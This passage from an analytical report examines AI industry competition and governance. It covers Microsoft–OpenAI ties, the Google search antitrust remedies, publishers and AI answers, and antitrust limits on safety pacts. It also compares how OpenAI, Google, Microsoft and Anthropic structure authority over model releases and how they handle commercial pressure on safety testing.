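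Microsoft had acquired that influence in 2019, when OpenAI sold nothing in Britain and the CMA saw no reason to investigate. By the time the partnership mattered, the deadline for reviewing the original deal had passed. The CMA said its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. A company can therefore gain a strong position in a new industry through steps that each look too small or too early to review.

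Microsoft's exclusive licence and its exclusive right to host OpenAI's API both ended in April 2026, and the company has prepared for a market with many models. In June 2026 it released seven models of its own, and it has invested in Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. 陆 reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said the public won't accept a future in which a few companies and models control the development of AI. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this view because it can rent out servers whichever model succeeds, but that interest does favour choice.

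### The Google search case

In August 2024 a federal court in Washington ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. Google handled about 90% of American search queries for years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and paid phone and browser makers tens of billions of dollars a year to be their exclusive default search engine.

Chatbots became popular while the case was under way, and the judge, Amit Mehta, had to decide whether a ruling about search should limit what Google did with Gemini. Google argued that it should not, because generative AI lay outside the markets at issue. Mehta disagreed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), reasoning that chatbots answer many of the same questions as search engines, so Google could use its dominance in search to gain an advantage in AI. But he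 also rejected the government's definition, which would have covered any product with generative AI. The restrictions apply only to products with a principal function of answering questions on a wide variety of topics, which includes Gemini but not a writing aid in Gmail.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) bars Google from requiring phone makers to install Gemini to get its app store, and from paying them to keep rival chatbots off their phones. Any deal for default placement must end within a year. Google must also give qualified competitors data about the web pages in its index and some data on how people use search, at little more than the cost of supplying it. These competitors can buy search results from Google for five years, at first for up to 40% of their American queries and then for a shrinking share, so that they have to build their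 own search engines. Google doesn't have to hand over its algorithms or trained language models.

Competitors may use the data in chatbots as well as search engines. The judge named Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that should easily qualify each year. The remedy for Google's market power will therefore help two other large companies. That is reasonable if the aim is to give Google serious rivals quickly, but less so if the aim is to spread power widely.

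Both sides have appealed:

| Proposed remedy | Judge Mehta's decision | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the Chrome browser | Rejected | Not part of the federal government's appeal |
| Ban on payments for default placement | Rejected, but deals limited to one year | Federal and state governments ask for a ban |
| Sharing of search data and results | Ordered, with limits | Google challenges it |
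| Limits on generative AI products | Ordered for products that answer general questions | Google challenges them |
| Protections for publishers | Rejected | Not part of the federal government's appeal |

The government and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. But they disagree about what the existing judgment requires. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has complained that the government wants measures that go beyond the judgment.

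The dispute over payments matters most for AI. Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) describes the yearly renegotiation as a chance for AI rivals to compete for the best placements. But suppose a phone's default is worth $1 billion a year to Google, which earns advertising money from every search, and $300 million to a chatbot company. Google can then win the contract every year by paying a little over $300 million. In a filing quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states argue that without a ban on payments Google will remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". The judge rejected a ban because it would harm third parties such as the phone and browser makers that rely on the payments. That harm is real, but it also means that Google's past conduct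 has given other companies a stake in its continuing to pay.

Commentators disagree about whether AI has made the antitrust case against Google less urgent. The Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* argues that generative AI disrupted Google's core business while the court was still considering remedies. MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies* reports that the judge, in his September 2025 remedies decision, found that no existing rival had taken market share from Google, but that generative AI might yet prove a "game changer". Economic Liberties' *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* argues that Gemini's success is a sign that Google is already extending its power into AI. Gemini could also have succeeded because it is a good model. Researchers could distinguish these explanations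 by comparing how often people choose Gemini where it is the default and where it is not.

A second federal judge found that Google held an illegal monopoly in advertising technology, but neither judge broke up the company (Hendrix, 2026, *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*). In Europe, Google has paid a $5.2 billion fine over Android and set aside $1.0 billion for two fines under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. It appealed those two fines in October 2026. Together they equal about 4% of Alphabet's net profit for one quarter.

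### Publishers and Google's AI answers

Google now often answers a question at the top of its results page, using information from websites that the reader may then never visit. Publishers complain that they can't realistically refuse, because keeping their pages out of these answers would also make them less visible in ordinary search. This complaint is about market power, and is separate from whether Google needs a copyright licence.

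Suppose a news site earns $100,000 a month, of which $60,000 comes from readers who arrive through Google. AI answers cut those visits by a quarter, which costs the site $15,000. If the site can refuse only by leaving Google's results, refusing costs $60,000, so it accepts the answers. A search engine that supplied only $5,000 of the site's income could not impose this choice, because the site would leave. The example assumes that publishers face an all-or-nothing choice. Settings that let them shorten or remove a page's preview give them a partial alternative, but they still lose traffic because a result with no preview attracts fewer clicks.

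A separate right to refuse would help less than publishers might hope. If one site withdrew, Google could usually answer from another site that had reported the same facts, and the site that withdrew would still lose visits. A site with exclusive reporting could bargain for payment, but most sites could bargain only as a group, and competition law limits what rivals may negotiate jointly.

Google's strongest reply is that readers want quick answers and that no website is entitled to traffic. This justifies offering the answers, but not requiring publishers to contribute to them in order to appear in search. Google could list publishers in search without using their work in the answers.

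Judge Mehta rejected the government's proposed protections for publishers, and the federal government's appeal doesn't seek to restore them. European regulators have been more receptive. The European Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI in December 2025, and in January 2026 the CMA proposed requiring Google to let publishers opt out of AI answers.

### The ethical argument against dominance

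Market power can be lawful and still be objectionable. The ethical case against it has three premises:

1. People and businesses depend on a few companies for search, office software and AI models, and cannot easily leave.
2. Companies can use this dependence to impose terms that people would reject if they had a real alternative.
3. When the same companies answer much of the public's questions, they gain influence over what people know, and the public has no say in how they use it.

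The conclusion is that such dominance needs a justification beyond customers' consent. The premises are better supported for some of the three companies than for others.

Dependence is weakest in the market for models themselves. Prices have fallen, and developers' leads have lasted only months. Anthropic was founded by former OpenAI employees years after OpenAI, and now has higher revenue than OpenAI. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the leaders can charge for similar abilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that no single model will dominate and that more companies are becoming interested in open models. A developer that raised its prices sharply would lose many of its business customers.

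None of this evidence is quite as reassuring as it looks. OpenAI's low prices depend on investors' money and may not last. Anthropic entered the market with billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, so its success doesn't show that a newcomer can succeed without a cloud company's backing. Someone who downloads an open-weight model still needs chips to run it, and often rents them from Microsoft, Google or Amazon. Competition among models can therefore be strong while market power shifts to the companies that supply the compute.

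The premise about unfair terms depends on the first premise. It is plausible for a publisher that needs Google's traffic, but much less so for a software company that can switch from GPT-5 to Gemini. An unwelcome term is also not necessarily unfair. A cloud company that builds a data centre for one customer can reasonably ask for a long contract, because it otherwise risks being left with an empty building.

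Falling prices hardly affect the third premise. Suppose a search company gives everyone excellent free answers, but they consistently favour one side in a dispute over a new tax. Few users would notice. The bias could be unintentional, since the company's engineers have to choose which sources to trust. Competing chatbots offer some protection because users can compare their answers, but most people accept the default. Newspapers and broadcasters have long held this kind of private power too. The argument is strongest where one company answers most questions, so it is more a criticism of Google than of OpenAI or Microsoft.

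### Whether safety rules shut out rivals

Some critics suspect that large developers support safety rules because the rules would keep out smaller competitors. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. For example, if every developer had to pay $10 million a year for audits, OpenAI would spend 0.02% of its annualised revenue, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend half of it. The start-up may close, and OpenAI may gain more from losing a competitor than it spends on the audits.

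A rule that applies only to large developers has the opposite effect. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) analyses this mathematically, using an established company and a newcomer that each train a simple statistical model. Each company labels some of its training data with the most useful answers and the rest with the safest ones, and the two kinds of answer partly conflict. Each company then makes its model as useful as it can without exceeding a limit on unsafe behaviour. The newcomer's limit is looser because regulators concentrate on developers that use the most compute and the public is less likely to notice a small company's failures.

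The researchers ask how much data the newcomer needs to match the established company's performance. They find that a limited amount is enough even if the established company has unlimited data, because more data can't remove the loss of performance that comes from training on safe answers. When the newcomer has no safety limit at all, the amount it needs is proportional to

(1/G)^(1/ν)

Here G is the performance that the established company gives up for safety, and ν measures how quickly more data improves a model. The researchers take ν to be 0.34, an estimate for language models. If a strict rule makes the established company use safe answers for half its data, and a looser rule for only 40%, G is 36% smaller under the looser rule. The newcomer then needs about 3.7 times as much data to catch up as it would under the strict rule. In this model, stricter safety demands on the established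 company make entry easier.

The newcomer loses this advantage as its safety limit approaches the incumbent's. Each time the gap between the two limits halves, the newcomer needs about 8 times as much data, or about 15 times as much once the gap is small. Exempting small developers from a safety rule could therefore increase competition, while applying the same rule to everyone could reduce it, even before counting the cost of audits.

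The model doesn't include compliance costs or the price of compute, which may matter more to a real start-up than data. It also assumes that safety makes a language model less useful. The more compatible safety and usefulness are, the smaller the newcomer's advantage. Because the newcomer catches up by being less safe, the public gets more competition but also more of the harms that the rule was meant to prevent. An exemption for small companies makes most sense when their models are also less dangerous.

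Large AI developers have taken different positions on state AI regulation. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google each asked the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced models. Lobbyists for Google and Microsoft reportedly supported a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill that July by 99 votes to 1. While California was considering SB 53, its law on reporting risks and safeguards, OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with European or federal arrangements instead. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Its main requirements apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so it posed little threat to start-ups.

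The companies mostly asked for fewer rules, or for one set of rules instead of fifty, which doesn't look like an effort to burden small rivals with regulation. A simpler explanation is that they wanted to reduce their own costs and legal risks. They may also have sincerely objected to fifty different laws because these would burden a small developer more than a large one.

OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill to limit liability for catastrophic accidents fits the charge of self-interest better, although the usual charge is that large developers gain an advantage from strict safety laws, and here the advantage would come from a weak one. The limit is worth most to a company with a lot to lose, because a start-up with $5 million could never pay a billion-dollar claim anyway.

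The White House accord is voluntary, so it can't keep anyone out of the market directly. It could do so indirectly if large customers began to buy only from developers with the same expensive auditors. Even then, a rule isn't bad just because it benefits the companies that support it. Airlines with good safety records, for example, gain when regulators ground careless competitors. The useful questions are whether the rule reduces a serious danger and whether a cheaper or more targeted version would work as well.

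### Competition law and agreements to slow down

More rivals weaken market power, but they may also intensify the race to develop AI. In Gan's model, each additional company makes development faster and a catastrophe more likely. The goals of preventing monopoly and avoiding reckless speed therefore seem to conflict.

The conflict is partly avoidable, because competition to sell models is different from competition to build the most powerful one. Letting ChatGPT compete to be the default assistant on phones, or letting every cloud provider sell OpenAI's models, gives customers more choice without creating another leading laboratory. These changes can still affect how quickly developers release models. If Google's default contracts come up for renewal every year, a developer has a new reason to release its best model shortly before the renewal date.

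Agreements to slow down development conflict more directly with competition law. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to train a model above a certain size for a year, safety researchers would gain time, but customers would have to make do with older models and perhaps pay higher prices. To a competition lawyer this would look like a cartel, because rivals would be jointly restricting what they offer. Good intentions would be a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that antitrust law doesn't allow the defence that competition is itself harmful, and that the engineers should take that argument to Congress.

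Competition law is strict about cooperation between competitors because companies can misuse it. In 1969 the US government accused the major carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting the accusation. AI developers could misuse a safety agreement in the same way, for example by agreeing that none of them will offer an expensive safeguard until all of them do.

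Several legal routes could make cooperation safer for the companies, and they differ in how much slowing down they would allow:

- Companies can hold back separately. Fudenberg and Koh show that rivals may keep pace with safety merely by watching each other, and parallel behaviour without an agreement is generally lawful in the United States. Private assurances between executives could turn it into an agreement.
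- They can cooperate on research and standards. An American law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, reduces the legal risk of joint research but generally doesn't protect promises to restrict each other's separate research. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, although a favourable answer doesn't stop customers from suing.
- The government can sponsor an agreement. Under the Defense Production Act, companies that carry out an approved voluntary agreement for national defence have a defence against antitrust claims. Officials first have to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the purpose.
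- Congress can pass an exemption for safety agreements, or set the limit itself. A legal limit on all developers would need no agreement between them, and rivals may lawfully lobby for it together.

Under existing law, companies should be able to share test results or agree on how to measure a danger, as long as they don't discuss prices or release plans. The meetings on safety standards planned under the White House accord could probably proceed on this basis. But a president's approval doesn't exempt companies from antitrust law, so an agreement to delay new models would need firmer legal protection than the accord provides. Legislation offers the clearest protection and would also bind companies that refused to join. However, it would give the largest developers a strong incentive to influence where Congress set the limit on new models, since a limit just above their current models and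 well beyond everyone else's would preserve their lead.

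## Who decides when profit and safety conflict

A person has a conflict of interest when they must judge a matter and stand to gain from one answer. Suppose a judge owns $50,000 of shares in a company that a customer is suing. The judge has a conflict as soon as they receive the case, even if they would have ruled fairly. Courts give such a case to another judge because nobody can check what swayed the first one, and the losing side would have good reason to doubt the ruling.

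A developer that decides whether its own model is safe enough to sell has a conflict of interest in this sense, however good its record. It can't simply leave the decision to outsiders, because the people who understand a new model best usually work for the company that made it. But it can give the decision to people who gain less from a release, or give an outsider the power to stop one. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have done this to very different degrees.

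### The company, its directors and its staff

Releasing a model can reward the company, its directors and its staff in different ways. The company gains sales. Directors, who oversee the managers and can dismiss the chief executive, often own shares and so can profit from a release too. Even a director without shares can have a conflict of interest, because whoever appoints directors can also decline to keep them. For example, a director chosen by the founders has a reason to agree with them.

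Staff at all these companies receive part of their pay in shares. Suppose an engineer who runs safety tests holds $2 million of shares in a developer that sells little besides its models. If a delayed release would cut the developer's valuation by 5%, honestly reporting a failed test could cost the engineer $100,000. At a company with many other businesses, the same delay might lower the share price by 0.5%, and an engineer with the same holding would lose $10,000. Shares can also make staff more careful, since a disaster would destroy their savings, but the cost of a delay is certain and comes first.

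Shares can also discourage people from speaking out. In May 2024 Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. The terms still mattered because former staff are one of the few sources outsiders have for learning how a developer tests its models.

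Forbidding a company's directors to consider profit may not change the incentives of its staff. An engineer with $100,000 at stake would still write the report that the directors read.

### OpenAI's nonprofit and the dismissal of Sam Altman

When OpenAI began taking outside investment in 2019, it created a company controlled by its nonprofit and capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could still make $1 billion, so investors still had plenty of reason to want growth. OpenAI also allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

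On November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do so, and the three who did not work for OpenAI held no shares in it. Within three days, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

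The employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. They were about to sell some of their shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion, about three times the company's valuation earlier that year, and the sale would probably have fallen through without him. But many of them also admired him, and the directors had explained almost nothing. These were all reasons to support his return, so nobody can tell how much the shares mattered.

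The evidence is mixed for the common view that the dispute was a fight between safety and profit. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that trust between Altman and the directors had broken down, and that concerns about safety, speed or finances had not caused the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, has said that he gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If he did, safety was part of the dispute, because the board needed accurate information to oversee those processes.

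The episode is better evidence about who held power at OpenAI. The directors could dismiss a chief executive but could not make the dismissal last, because nearly all the staff could leave together and a much richer company was ready to employ them. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's later effort to restructure to this dispute.

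### OpenAI's structure since October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to make its business a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object because they supervise charities. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. The two attorneys general eventually let a revised plan go ahead, on conditions set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in an agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025).

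The nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. It keeps these powers as long as it holds a special class of shares, which only the board can decide to give up.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt the release of a model, even when the model is within the limits in OpenAI's safety framework. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a company director.

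On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. This is stricter than the usual duty at a public benefit corporation, where directors must weigh both.

The group Not For Private Gain had campaigned against OpenAI's original plan. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the outcome a substantial improvement but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose. The most serious objection is that the nonprofit's and the company's boards consisted almost entirely of the same people. Kolter was the only exception at first, and the conditions required just one more within a year. Someone on both boards may have to decide, as a nonprofit director, whether to remove themselves from the company's board. Directors with both roles must take annual training on their duties, but training doesn't change who appoints them or what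 they stand to lose.

The ban on weighing profit also covers only safety and security. Not For Private Gain criticizes it for not explicitly extending to areas such as lobbying. Some decisions inside the company could also fall outside the ban. For example, if the directors treat a March launch date and a $20 million testing budget as business decisions, they can consider profit when setting them, even though the date and the budget determine what the safety committee will know when it votes.

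The nonprofit has its own financial interest in the company, having received about 26% of it, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this target could bias the safety committee towards speed. The target requires average growth of about 17% a year, so postponing one model by a month would hardly affect the chance of meeting it, but a year without releases might. The stake also pays for the nonprofit's charitable work, so even a director who owns no shares could push for speed out of a sincere belief that a higher share price will help cure more diseases.

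OpenAI's shareholders can also remove directors, but only by a two-thirds vote and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. After the restructuring, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, and staff and other investors held about 47%. If votes follow those stakes, removing a director against the nonprofit's wishes would take about nine-tenths of the shares the nonprofit does not hold, so staff and other investors could not do it without Microsoft. Replacing the whole board would take at least two years, and the nonprofit would choose every successor.

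Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because it had never imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman partly contradicts this view, since the nonprofit did try to impose something, but the way it ended supports Weissman. Halting one model would be easier than dismissing a popular chief executive, because staff would lose some money and time and have much less reason to resign together.

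The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks its promises. The nonprofit must tell California before any material change to the committee's authority, and give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or control. Private enforcement has been less successful. Elon Musk, an early donor, sued OpenAI and Altman over its shift away from its original nonprofit purpose, but a jury rejected the $150 billion lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk had a conflict of interest too, because he owned xAI, a competitor that stood to gain if OpenAI lost.

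### Google and Microsoft

DeepMind's founders tried to get independent oversight from inside a large company. When Google bought the laboratory in 2014, it reportedly agreed to create an ethics board, but it never disclosed the board's members. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years negotiating for more autonomy, including a nonprofit-like legal structure. Its founders reasoned that a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that year. It had covered DeepMind's losses for years and had an obvious commercial reason to refuse.

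Google's own managers decide whether to delay a Gemini release. Under Google's 2025 safety framework, internal councils of executives and specialists review models that come near a dangerous level of ability. The head of Google DeepMind and Sundar Pichai can each hold a model back. Pichai can overrule everyone below him, and Alphabet's board can overrule Pichai. No outside body has a veto like that of OpenAI's safety committee.

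Alphabet's board could still lawfully postpone a model on the ground that an accident would hurt the company, because American courts rarely second-guess directors who act in good faith and inform themselves properly. But the law doesn't require such caution, and Google's promises have been informal. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, recalls that Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 stock market listing, where it had no legal force.

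Microsoft's arrangements are similar. Its 2025 framework for the most capable models leaves the final decision on a high-risk model to the executives in charge of AI governance, and commits the company to pause if it can't reduce a risk sufficiently. Those executives report to the people responsible for sales. But Microsoft sells many other products, so its executives have less reason than OpenAI's to fear that delaying one model will badly hurt the year's results.

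Microsoft's shareholding in OpenAI gives it no right to appoint directors, and it gave up its observer's seat on the board in July 2024. It can block the removal of directors but can't remove them itself. In 2023, Microsoft's money and computing power helped Altman because they enabled it to take on his staff. Microsoft can also refuse to offer an OpenAI model in its products, which would reduce the model's sales but not stop its release.

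A harder case would arise if OpenAI's safety committee halted a model that Microsoft wanted. Under the terms OpenAI published in October 2025, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research included models meant only for internal use. Those terms don't settle whether Microsoft could release a model the committee had halted, and the committee has no authority over Microsoft.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

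Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, is a public benefit corporation like OpenAI, but its directors have a looser duty. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before selling shares to the public, they must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. They can therefore consider lost revenue when making a safety decision, which OpenAI's directors cannot.

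The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of Anthropic's directors, is more independent, however. It holds one special share that carries no right to profits. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and none of the four now serving runs it. They are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). None is known mainly for work on AI safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, judges that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

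The trust's majority also depends on a director it can't choose alone. Ortutay explains that the trust elects three of the seven directors and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, who decides the vote if the other six split evenly, but it needs the consent of a board committee to appoint or remove that director, and the founders will probably control that committee. The blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, describes the arrangement before the listing, when the trust elected four directors, though one of those seats was vacant. By these accounts, the listing ended the trust's power to choose a fourth director alone.

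The seven founders jointly control another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything the trust doesn't decide. They keep this power even if they give away nearly all their ordinary shares, and lose it only once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes go the way the public voted.

Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees have their own class of shares, which votes only on certain limited matters. This gives a say in the decision to people whose savings depend on the share price. But employees may also be the first to notice if the trustees become careless or hostile to the company's purpose, so removing their vote would have a drawback too.

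The trust has no power to run the company from day to day. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, the chief executive and a senior employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether Anthropic has assessed a model's risks adequately. A release needs approval from both the board and the trust only if the case for it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create similar risks. That exception is well chosen, because every competing company can make that argument.

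The registration statement tells investors that safety could cost them money. According to Sharma, it says test results may lead the company to delay a release, restrict access or keep a model from general use. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the statement also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thinks the statement still plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. On that reading, Anthropic will slow development only if the whole industry does.

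### Whether public shareholders weaken restraint

Many people expect a stock market listing to make a developer less careful. The journalist Kevin Roose, quoted in Futurism, argues that delaying a model was already hard for developers that had raised enormous sums, and gets much harder once large funds and pensioners own their shares. Shareholders could vote, sue or sell their shares to press a developer not to delay.

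According to Anthropic's registration statement, buyers of ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote. Such arrangements are no longer unusual, and investors have accepted them from companies they want to own. Lichtenberg cites figures by the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

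Lawsuits are a real threat at an ordinary company. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong owner, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders, because it was far more than their advisers thought the company was worth. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. Investors also have little ground to complain about a late release if they read before buying shares that releases might be late.

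Founder control does little to protect a company from investors selling their shares. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half of the votes at Alphabet, so its other investors cannot outvote them, but those investors could still drive the share price down sharply after the third-quarter results. A falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the value of staff pay, which may lead staff to leave for a competitor. OpenAI also depends on investors' opinion, but it sells shares in occasional funding rounds, while a listed company's share price changes every few seconds. Public shareholders therefore probably weaken a company's restraint, mainly by affecting its funding and staff pay rather than by controlling the board.

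The main reply is that a listed company has to tell the public more. Gadinis expects many people to question Anthropic and the company to answer, partly because it wants investors' trust. Disclosure can also make it riskier to break a safety rule in secret. If a company tells investors that it tests every model before release and then skips the test, shareholders can sue over the false statement, though the company can still abandon the rule openly.

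However, much of this information concerns investors. The risk section of Anthropic's filing is about 69,800 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it contains little about the risks to everyone else. A filing for investors has to describe harm to outsiders only where it could cost the company money, so it tends to leave out the externalities that matter most here.

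Founder control allows founders to put safety ahead of profit, but it doesn't ensure that they will. Anthropic's founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company, and have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledge reduces each founder's personal gain from a higher share price. But a founder who plans to spend the money on good causes could still want a higher price, because it would fund more of them.

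The rules that keep out impatient shareholders also make it harder for shareholders worried about safety to act. Sharma points out that outside investors can sue to enforce the terms of the trust only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them until the case ends, and few investors could afford that many shares. At a Delaware public benefit corporation, shareholders with a much smaller stake can sue over whether directors have properly balanced the competing interests, but people who own no shares cannot.

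### One ambiguous test

Suppose each company has a finished model that would bring in $1 billion a month. Under the company's framework, the model must not give a novice useful help with a biological weapon in more than 5% of attempts. In the last test, it gave such help in 3 of 50 attempts, or 6%. The model has failed, but the result is ambiguous because a true rate anywhere between about 2% and 16% could easily produce it. Another month of testing would give a much clearer answer.

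| | Who can halt the release | Who can overrule them | What they gain from releasing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Managers; the nonprofit's safety committee | Only the nonprofit's board can undo the committee's decision, by changing its members or powers | The nonprofit owns roughly a quarter of the company; staff own shares |
| Google | Internal councils; the head of Google DeepMind; Pichai | Pichai, then Alphabet's board | Managers own shares, but one model moves the price little |
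| Microsoft | The executives in charge of AI governance | The chief executive, then the board | Managers own shares, and one model matters even less |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board | The board; the trust only by replacing directors | Founders and staff own shares; trustees gain nothing |

OpenAI has the strongest written power to stop this model. The committee could halt it even if a second look put the rate at 4%, inside the limit. Shareholders cannot remove the committee's chair, because they vote only on the company's directors. Those directors may not mention the $1 billion when they discuss the test. But the delay would also hurt OpenAI most. The lost sales equal about 30% of its monthly revenue, compared with about 18% at Anthropic and less than 4% at Microsoft, and OpenAI needs investors' confidence to cover its losses. The committee's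 members would know this even if no one mentioned it.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide first. They might be tempted to argue that a competitor's model already helps novices in 7% of attempts, so one more at 6% adds little danger. If they relied heavily on that argument, the trustees, who have nothing to gain from the release, would have to approve it. If they argued instead that 6% is within the margin of error, the rule would not require the trustees' approval. The same release could therefore face a much easier review because of how its supporters described it.

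Google and Microsoft could delay a release more easily than other developers, and no investor could force either of them to hurry. But everyone with the power to stop a release works for the company or sits on its board, and nobody would have to explain to an outsider why the company went ahead. This structure would work well under a cautious chief executive, but it would let an ambitious one release a model without delay.

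Sharma suggests that before a launch, finance chiefs calculate what a 90-day delay would cost, so that the board knows whether the company could afford it. In this case, the delay would cost $3 billion. Anthropic could easily afford one such delay, since Mowshowitz estimates that it has $131 billion on hand. A halt of several years would be much harder, because by his estimate Anthropic has also committed to buy roughly $800 billion of compute. OpenAI would have to raise the $3 billion from investors, who might reasonably ask what was wrong with the model.

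Any of these companies could release the model without openly overruling anyone. Whoever writes up the 3 attempts out of 50 can honestly call the result either "above the limit" or "not clearly above the limit". OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's board would mostly see what staff chose to tell them, and those staff own shares. A company could reduce this problem with little effort by deciding before the test that an ambiguous result counts as a failure until the model passes a second test, and by sending the raw numbers straight to someone with no shares. Anyone who wanted to release the model would then have to argue for an exception under their own name.

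## Whether commercial pressure has changed safety decisions

A developer can have a strong commercial reason to cut a safety test short and still run the test in full. Pressure alone therefore doesn't establish that the company gave way to it. A convincing case of influence needs three things:

1. The company had a commercial reason for the choice when it made it, such as a rival's launch.
2. The choice departed from the company's own rule or promise, or from the advice of its own experts.
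3. No technical explanation accounts for the choice equally well.

Suppose Larkspur, the invented chatbot company, requires 14 days of testing but releases a model after nine, just before a rival's launch. If its engineers had automated the tests and finished them all early, the third condition is not met. If they skipped the last few tests, commercial pressure is the best explanation.

These conditions can miss cases where commercial pressure changes the rules themselves. If Larkspur had shortened its rule to nine days in January because it expected a race in March, nothing it did in March would have broken the rule. Changes to a company's rules therefore need the same scrutiny as breaches. When a company makes a cautious decision, it is useful to ask whether caution cost it money and whether it would have had to be cautious anyway.

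The third condition is often the hardest to settle. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI faced heavy competition, but it also said that automation had made its testing more efficient. One person who tested GPT-4 told the paper that some dangerous abilities had been discovered only after two months. That is a reason to worry about short tests, but it is plausible rather than proven that OpenAI shortened them because of commercial pressure.

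### Bing Chat and Bard

Google had working chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but it kept them from the general public. In December, its head of AI told staff that Google had more reputation at risk than a start-up and had to move more conservatively. The same month, The New York Times reported that managers had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Google announced its chatbot Bard on February 6, 2023, a day before Microsoft presented Bing Chat, and opened Bard to the public in March.

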